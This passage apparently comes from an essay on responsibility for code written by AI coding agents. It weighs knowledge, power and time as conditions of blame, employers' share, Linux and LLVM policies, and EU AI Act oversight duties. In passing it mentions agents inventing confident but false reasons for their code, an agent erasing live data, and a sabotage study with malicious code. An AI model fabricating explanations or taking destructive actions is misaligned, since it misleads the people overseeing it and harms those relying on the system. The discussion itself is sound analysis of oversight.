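As the comparison shows, a person can answer for work without reading all of it. But the director relies on other people's understanding. If refunds fail, the director can call the programmer who wrote that part. Tavantzis and colleagues accept that one person's ignorance need not be a problem as long as somebody else on the team can fill the gap, but when agents write the code, there may be no such person.

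One could instead ask the agent. This can work well while the session is still available, as suggested by the high scores of directly questioned agents in the study by Xu and colleagues. Weeks later, a new session has to infer the reasons for the code from the code itself and whatever records exist. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason" instead of admitting ignorance. Human authors also misremember and make excuses, but they remember at least some of what they were trying to do.

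Another practitioner in the review says that an agent session's knowledge disappears when the session ends, whereas a departing senior engineer's knowledge survives in colleagues' memories, notes and messages. This is too pessimistic for teams that keep session logs. Willison, for example, recovered lost files from one. But a log mostly records what an agent did and may omit the reasons. A programmer who once caused a double refund will probably remember it for years, even if nobody writes it down.

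Human programmers also have a reason to speak up when something seems wrong, because hiding a fault risks their reputation, their colleagues' trust and perhaps their job. The director's trust depends partly on this incentive. An agent loses nothing when the shop pays out twice, so the moderator has to use tests, permissions and audits instead.

So the analogy supports developers leaving most code unread, as long as a person understands the parts that could do serious harm.

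### Knowledge, power and time

Participants in a focus group that Oertel and colleagues cite described cognitive debt as a risk of accepting responsibility for parts of a system one does not fully understand. This raises the question of whether such responsibility is fair. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew enough about what was happening, had the power to change it, and had time to use that power.
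2. A developer supervising many agents lacks at least one of these for most of what the agents do.
3. Therefore, the developer is not responsible for most of what the agents do.

The idea behind the first step goes back at least to Aristotle, who excused, within limits, people who acted under force or through ignorance. The three requirements resemble the conditions of oversight, so if the argument is sound, people stop being responsible where their oversight ends. Each requirement faces an objection.

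One can object to the need for knowledge because ignorance is sometimes a person's own fault. A developer who approves a change to refunds without opening it can't excuse the result by saying they didn't know what was in it. This objection is convincing if the developer could have found the fault, but less so if they read the code carefully and a competent colleague would have missed it too. Being warned about a danger doesn't guarantee understanding it either. In the sabotage experiment that Long and colleagues cite, 56% of developers accepted malicious code despite an explicit warning.

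The objection about power is that a person who couldn't stop a particular action may still have been able to prevent the situation. Whoever chose to run the agents unsupervised, with access to live data and no permission prompt, is responsible for that choice, even if an agent then erased the data in a second while they were asleep. If the choice was reckless, they are to blame even though nobody could have intervened in time.

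This view covers only harm that the person could reasonably have foreseen, so they aren't as much to blame for every unlikely fault as if they had written it deliberately. It also applies only to someone who really had a choice.

Developers often create their own shortage of time. A pull request can usually wait until tomorrow, and nobody has to start a tenth agent while nine results await review. However, if a manager demands all ten results by the evening, the manager causes the shortage.

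The original argument therefore excuses some individual actions but fails as a general excuse. A developer may not be to blame for a particular line but still be responsible for how they let agents produce and merge it. They may also have to repair damage they are not to blame for, because answering for a system includes fixing it.

### Three cases

A developer who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, enough to read 16 lines at 400 lines an hour. Unless the changes are tiny or nearly identical, the developer can't have examined them. The developer could have refused them and, if nobody imposed the pace, had time to approve fewer, and so is responsible for approving without knowledge. The developer has also misled colleagues who take an approval to mean that somebody has looked. It would have been more honest to label the changes as unreviewed when merging them,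 so that other people could decide whether to add checks.

But if all 200 changes replace the same outdated function in the same way, a developer who has studied the replacement, tested it and looked for exceptions may know enough about all of them.

A second developer designs good checks but reads none of the code. They don't know what is in any particular change, but they know what the checks cover, how often sampled changes are faulty and how much harm a fault could do. They are mainly responsible for the checks, which they had time to think about before the agents started. If a spelling mistake gets through on a help page, they should have it corrected, but they have hardly done anything wrong. They are to blame, however, if double refunds get through because no check compared refunds with payments, since that gap was obvious.

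But checks stay sound only if people also read a sample of the merged changes. The second developer reads nothing, so somebody else has to do that. Good checks also don't prepare anyone to take over on Saturday evening. If the system can do serious harm, this developer still has to make sure somebody understands its critical parts.

A third developer has been ordered to supervise 12 agents. Each works for 20 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of attention, including review, so by the fan-out formula one person can supervise about two. The developer doesn't have time to gain the necessary knowledge and has no authority to reduce the number of agents. Most of the responsibility for overlooked faults belongs to whoever gave the order.

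Some of the responsibility stays with the developer, who can still tell the employer that the reviews are not happening, examine the riskiest changes first and refuse to mark unread code as reviewed. If the developer says nothing and approves everything, the employer may reasonably believe that the arrangement works.

### The employer's share

An employer usually decides how many people supervise the agents, which tools they have, what deadlines they face and whether they get paid time to study the code. These decisions can make careful supervision possible or impossible before an individual developer does anything. If an employer rewards merged changes, it encourages developers to approve them too quickly and can't fairly blame them for doing so.

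The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but may take the blame when it fails, which protects the company and the system's reputation. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers. Requiring a human signature on every change can put the signer in this position if they have no time to read the changes.

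But an employer can be fully responsible for setting an impossible workload while a developer is fully responsible for lying about a review, because one's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. The company generally has to put things right for customers in either case, so the shop can't keep a customer's money on the grounds that its moderator was overworked.

The same questions about knowledge, power and time apply to the employer. If a company measures how long reviews take, hears from its developers that they can't keep up, and adds more agents anyway, it meets all three conditions. A company that never asked whether its developers could keep up may be responsible for not knowing.

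### What open-source projects require

Two major open-source projects have strict rules on who is responsible for AI-generated code. One is Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most servers and every Android phone. Its policy, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that a contributor has the right to submit the code. The human submitter is responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code, complying with the licence and "taking full responsibility for the contribution". If an assistant looks for bugs, a person must send the reports.

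A September 2026 copy of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* also asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag when they have used AI. A copy from 5 November does not, but its wording on human responsibility is the same. A project can change its rules on disclosing AI use separately from its rules on who answers for the code.

LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, allows contributors to use any tools they like but requires "a human in the loop". Under LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy*, contributors must read and review everything a language model has written before asking others to review it. They count as the authors, are fully accountable for the work, and should be able to answer questions about it. LLVM advises newcomers to start with small contributions they can fully understand.

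LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project adopted these rules after a rise in low-quality AI-assisted submissions during 2025. The rules protect reviewers' time as well as the code. Without them, a volunteer could spend an hour checking whether a change works when a contributor generated it in a minute.

Neither project would accept the second developer's method, because both require contributors to read the code however good the checks are. This requirement suits projects that take work from strangers and maintain it for decades. Companies such as OpenAI can choose differently for their own products, since they also control the checks and bear more of the consequences of mistakes. The policies can't ensure understanding, because a contributor can sign without reading, just as a developer can approve without looking. LLVM's expectation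 that authors answer questions is a better safeguard, because a reviewer can test whether they can.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal rule on human oversight, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, applies to high-risk AI systems, not to coding agents as such. High-risk systems include AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that repairs a shop's refund code is normally not high-risk. But if agents help to build an AI system that ranks job applicants, that system has to comply whoever wrote its code.

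Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

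These duties explicitly cover knowledge and power. They only imply a need for enough time, since a person with two seconds for each decision can hardly oversee anything effectively. The Act places these duties on both providers and the organizations that use the systems, so a company can't comply just by naming an employee as supervisor. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize such frameworks for assuming oversight is feasible without closely examining what it looks like in practice.

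Under the original Act, Article 14 would apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The binding dates depend on the final amendment, so anyone who has to comply should check the current consolidated text of the Act.
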